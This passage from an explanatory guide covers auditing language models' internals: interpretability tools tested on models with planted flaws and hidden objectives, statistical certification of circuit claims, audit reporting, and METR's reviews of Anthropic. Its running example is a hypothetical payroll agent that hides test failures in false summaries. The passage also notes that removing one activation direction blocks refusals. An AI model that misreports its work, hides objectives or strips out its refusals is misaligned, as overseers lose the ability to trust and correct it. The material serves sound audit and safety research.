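Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools still did not help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each one.

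The researchers' explanation is that planted behaviours often leave a concept in the model's activations that has nothing to do with the prompt, and an agent can simply report it. By contrast, the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' output normally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

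This is a serious objection to judging white-box tools by planted flaws, but the test also has limits. The agents could read activations but not change them, which excluded ablation and activation patching, the usual ways to test what causes a behaviour. Anyone can also answer this kind of question by editing the prompt and running the model. Internal tools are most useful for questions that editing the prompt can't settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for using internal tools on those questions too, but it is indirect evidence.

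The researchers also re-examined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including Claude's Russian answers and the rigged calculator. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. These guesses still need to be confirmed, but they cost almost nothing, so an auditor should ask for one first. A full investigation by editing prompts costs about $1 to $2 per behaviour, and the researchers have published a set of them for Qwen3-32B.

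The agent's size therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the weak white-box results on AuditBench. The tasks differ, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents improve.

A better tool can also help without a stronger agent. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra connections, on about 600 models with known planted behaviours so that each model would describe its own behaviour. Adding the adapter to the AuditBench models raised the standard agent's success rate to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the improvement may be very small. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, again far more than the agent managed to use.

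On a copy of the model with the hidden objective, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective itself. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the success of such adapters ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and the fine-tuning setup.

### Effects of the planting method

How researchers plant a flaw can matter as much as the tool used to find it. In the small models that Szablewski and colleagues trained, activation oracles identified the planted habit 41.1% of the time when models had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time when they had learned it by imitating another model. Mixing unrelated text into the training had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons, the habit was clearly harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

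Planting a flaw can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models with the same false beliefs about baking. Both expressed them in 71% of tests, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. The researchers read both with the logit lens, which applies the model's output table to activations from earlier layers. Words related to baking appeared more often in the model that did not repeat itself. Across 19 such models, the flaw tended to be easier to read in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage seems to make some flaws harder to find, whereas the traces of narrow fine-tuning make them easier to find, so lowering a test result cannot correct for both effects.

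Some test models rarely show the flaws planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. If an auditor fails to find a behaviour that a model hardly ever shows, the problem may be the test model rather than the audit method.

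### A test for Qwen3-32B

An auditor can use these lessons to test a method on Qwen3-32B itself. A separate team would plant flaws like the ones on the auditor's list in copies of the model, using several training methods. The team would check that each copy shows its flaw and otherwise works about as well as the original. It would then add some copies with only harmless fine-tuning, without telling the auditor how many.

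The test needs more copies than most published exercises have used. If an auditor finds the flaw in 6 of 10 copies, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% success rate runs from 26% to 88%. Finding it in 24 of 40 narrows the interval to about 43% to 75%. Clean copies are just as necessary. If the auditor wrongly reports a flaw in none of ten clean copies, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 26%.

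In the earlier ranking of risks, the measured success rate can replace the guessed 30% chance of finding a planted trigger. A lower figure would be safer for an auditor worried about natural flaws.

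## Deciding when to stop and what to report

Blind tests measure how often a method finds planted flaws, but an auditor also has to decide when there is enough evidence for a particular claim. Suppose the auditor of the payroll agent has found three attention heads in Qwen3-32B that seem to carry the test result into the summary. The auditor checks this with activation patching on pairs of logs that differ only in the result, and the summary changes to match the other log for 19 of the first 20 pairs. The auditor would like to report that patching these heads works more than 90% of the time, but if the true rate were exactly 90%, 39% of such tests would still give a result at least this good.

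### How many trials a claim needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, proved that no test can reliably establish such a claim in fewer trials, on average, than

log(1/α) ÷ D

Here α is the chance of asserting a false claim that the auditor is willing to accept, and log is the natural logarithm. D measures how well one trial distinguishes the real model from the nearest one that would make the claim false. For the three heads, that is a model in which they work exactly 90% of the time. If their true rate is p, then

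D = p × log(p ÷ 0.9) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ 0.1)

Suppose p is 0.95. A success is then about 1.056 times as likely as it would be at 90%, and a failure is half as likely. Together, the 19 successes and one failure favour 95% over 90% by 1.056^19 × 0.5, or about 1.4 to 1. An α of 0.05 requires 20 to 1, which takes about nine times as many trials. The minimum rises steeply as the true rate approaches 90%:

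| True rate | D | Minimum trials at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0713 | about 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 91% | 0.000573 | about 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.000141 | about 21,000 |

Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. At exactly 90%, D is zero and no number of trials is enough.

Practical tests need more trials than the minimum because the auditor doesn't know the true rate in advance. In simulated audits of a small language model, the test that He and colleagues designed took a median of 2.3 times the minimum. That would be about 410 trials for a true rate of 95% and 12,000 for 91%.

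A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second could run Qwen3-32B on 5,200 pairs of 1,000-token logs in about half an hour, but writing that many realistic pairs is harder. If a small pilot suggests a rate of about 91%, the auditor may do better to claim only that the heads work more than 85% of the time, which lowers the minimum to about 190 pairs. The auditor has to choose the threshold before running the trials that count, and must not reuse the pilot's results in them.

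### Stopping early without extra errors

An auditor who checks an ordinary average after every trial and stops as soon as it looks good will assert too many false claims. The test by He and colleagues lets the auditor check after every trial. It compares how well the results fit a fixed mixture of possible rates with how well they fit the best-fitting rate that would make the claim false. The auditor can assert the claim as soon as the mixture fits 1/α times better, and the chance of a false assertion stays below α whenever the auditor stops.

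Researchers more often measure a circuit on a batch of prompts and report the result. He and colleagues tried this on six small language models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. An auditor relying on this simple estimate would have asserted the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Using the team's own test, the auditor would have asserted none of them in 3,600 audits.

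Testing many claims raises the chance that at least one is wrong. An auditor with 20 claims can use an α of 0.0025 for each, which keeps the chance of any false assertion below 5%. This only doubles the minimum number of trials per claim, because log(400) is twice log(20).

### Live audits of seven models

He and colleagues tried their method on seven models with 0.36 billion to 7.6 billion connections. The tasks were the sentences with Mary and John, recalling capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and ran a pilot to estimate how well the sets worked. They wrote down each claim, such as "at most three heads are enough to work more than 90% of the time", with a predicted number of trials, before testing it on new prompts.

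Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range, which was meant to be right 80% of the time, so an auditor can estimate in advance how many trials this kind of test will need. The search and pilot took about 8 million interventions, and the careful final tests of the certified claims took another 340,000, only about 4% more.

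Showing that no smaller set would do takes much more work, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. In a model with 576 heads, ruling out all the pairs took about 331,000 trials, or two per pair. At that rate, ruling out all the pairs in Qwen3-32B would take about 17 million trials.

The method also worked for a safety mechanism. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that removing one direction from the running vector prevents more than 90% of refusals of harmful requests.

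These guarantees have limits that matter for an audit:

- They apply only to the kinds of prompt the auditor sampled.
- Outputs alone sometimes carry no evidence. He and colleagues built two tiny networks with different wiring but identical outputs at the moment of measurement. No number of input-output trials could distinguish them, while recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.
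- The method cannot test a claim such as "The model has no secret trigger", which names no parts and gives no success rate.

The largest model was also less than a quarter of the size of Qwen3-32B, and every circuit task had a one-token answer. A false summary is a messier behaviour and could take more resources to examine.

### Measuring what is left unexplained

Certified claims can still leave most of a behaviour unexplained. To measure the remainder, the auditor replaces the examined parts with the activations that the explanation predicts, then runs the model and sees how much worse it gets. A common summary is

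share explained = (loss with the parts off − loss with the explanation) ÷ (loss with the parts off − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.00, switching the parts off raises it to 3.00, and putting the explanation in their place lowers it to 2.10. The explanation accounts for 90% of the parts' contribution. But if the auditor switches the parts off in a cruder way that raises the loss to 6.00, the same explanation scores 97.5%. An audit report should therefore give all three losses. The 73% figure for Goodfire's neuron descriptions is a score of this kind.

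An explanation that leaves only a small loss unexplained can easily miss a rare, harmful mechanism. Suppose a secret phrase appears in one prompt in a million, and the explanation leaves out the mechanism that responds to it. Even if the loss on those prompts rises by 5, a large increase, the average rises by only 0.000005. The unexplained 0.10 in the example is 20,000 times as large. Even if the auditor reduced it to 0.001, it would still be 200 times the effect of the mechanism.

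For a known behaviour, the auditor should measure the behaviour itself. Suppose the payroll agent hides 40% of failures. If it still hides 38% when the explanation replaces the examined parts, the explanation covers nearly all of what those parts do for this behaviour. If the rate drops to 10%, the explanation is missing something important. The auditor can also read the prompts on which the original and altered models differ most, but this reveals a rare mechanism only if the sample contains a prompt that triggers it.

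The auditor of the payroll agent can reasonably stop once the main claims have passed their tests, the explanation reproduces most of the false summaries, and another week of work would probably not change what the company does. If the budget runs out before a claim is settled, the auditor should report that claim as unresolved, not false. With 1,000 trials and a true rate of 91%, for example, no valid test has more than about a 42% chance of establishing that the rate is above 90%.

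### What the audit report should contain

According to the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should explain what they set out to test and which contexts their results apply to. An audit of a model's insides needs more detail, because readers also have to know which parts the auditor examined. Here are invented entries for the payroll audit:

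| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claims tested | Replacing the outputs of three named heads changes the summary to match the other log more than 90% of the time; certified at α = 0.05 after 430 trials |
| Parts covered | All 4,096 heads ranked by an estimate, the top 200 tested exactly, no neurons examined |
| Inputs covered | English logs from two testing programs, up to 8,000 tokens long |
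| Access | Weights, prompts and tools, but not the company's training data |
| Error rates | The method found the planted flaw in 24 of 40 test copies and wrongly reported one in 1 of 10 clean copies |
| Unexplained remainder | The agent hides 40% of failures, or 33% with the explanation in place |
| Left out, and why | Secret triggers, because the search needed 200 hours and the company paid for 100 |

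The last row is easy to neglect, but without it a manager might assume that the auditor had looked for triggers and found none. The report should also include claims that failed their tests, because a reader who sees only the successes cannot tell how many claims the auditor tested.

Readers also need to know who paid for an audit and who could change the text of the report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, briefly disclosed both in its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers can tell that the check was light because METR also disclosed that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, and that it had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

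How much evidence to publish is harder to decide. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much as possible. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult judgements. Readers who see the evidence can make those judgements themselves and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Other developers can learn which safety methods work.

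This argument applies well to interpretability, where researchers still disagree about how useful descriptions of neurons are. But auditors have good reasons to withhold some things. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian guidance as recommending openness, except for details such as data on dangerous weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. Published test prompts can also end up in training data, which spoils them for later tests.

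### When readers cannot see the evidence

Most of the evidence behind an audit of a proprietary network could stay secret, as it did when METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

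Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It had already explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives evaluators deep access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety.

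Outside readers can still examine the analysis of benchmark scores. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers who prefer one of these alternatives can use its result.

But the main conclusion also depended on the hidden evidence, which included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers cannot check how METR weighed this evidence. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is also hard for outsiders to assess.

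Readers can easily infer too much from a gap like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right, and METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also reported that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how the company divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted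 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Even so, the public learned something from METR's access. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

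An auditor of a proprietary model should negotiate similar rights before starting. Even if the developer won't let the auditor reveal which heads it found, the auditor could ask to publish the claims, the kinds of prompt, and the numbers of successes and failures. Readers could then check whether the counts support the claims, though not whether the prompts were fair. The auditor should also mark every conclusion that rests on hidden evidence, as METR tried to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. With Qwen3-32B, the auditor can publish the list of heads, the prompts and the code, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the test.

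### What should reopen an audit

An audit report can specify in advance which changes would leave its findings valid. Anthropic did something similar in 2025. It argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), applied this assessment to future models within a stated scope.

Auditors should reopen an audit after new training, even if the model's test scores stay the same. Across ten training runs of a small language model, He and colleagues compared successive saved versions. In 106 of the 161 cases where accuracy on a task had changed by less than two percentage points, the size of the smallest working set of heads they could find had changed. In one run, accuracy on the sentences with Mary and John stayed between 94% and 100%, while the share of prompts on which the best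 single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

Those versions came from pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning may change less. The auditor can check this with little work by repeating the final test on the same heads, and needs to search again only if they fail.

Giving an agent new tools can make an audit out of date even if the network's connections stay the same. If the company lets the payroll agent send payments itself, a false summary could leave staff unpaid before any manager reads it, so the auditor should rate that risk as more severe. The agent will also read messages from banks, which no earlier trial included. The auditor should redo the ranking of risks and repeat the important tests with these messages.

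After an incident, the auditor first has to establish whether the audit covered the behaviour involved. A repair that works more than 90% of the time can still fail sometimes, so one more false summary does not refute the claim that it does. Ten false summaries in the next 30 failed test runs would be strong evidence against the claim, since a repair that worked 90% of the time would do that badly in only about one in 2,200 sets of 30 runs. For this comparison, the company has to count every failed run, not just those that led to complaints.

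If the audit did not cover the behaviour, the auditor should add the harm to the list of risks and investigate it as a new claim, because repeating the old tests will not help much. In July 2026, METR published an outline for outside investigations of this kind. It covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings.
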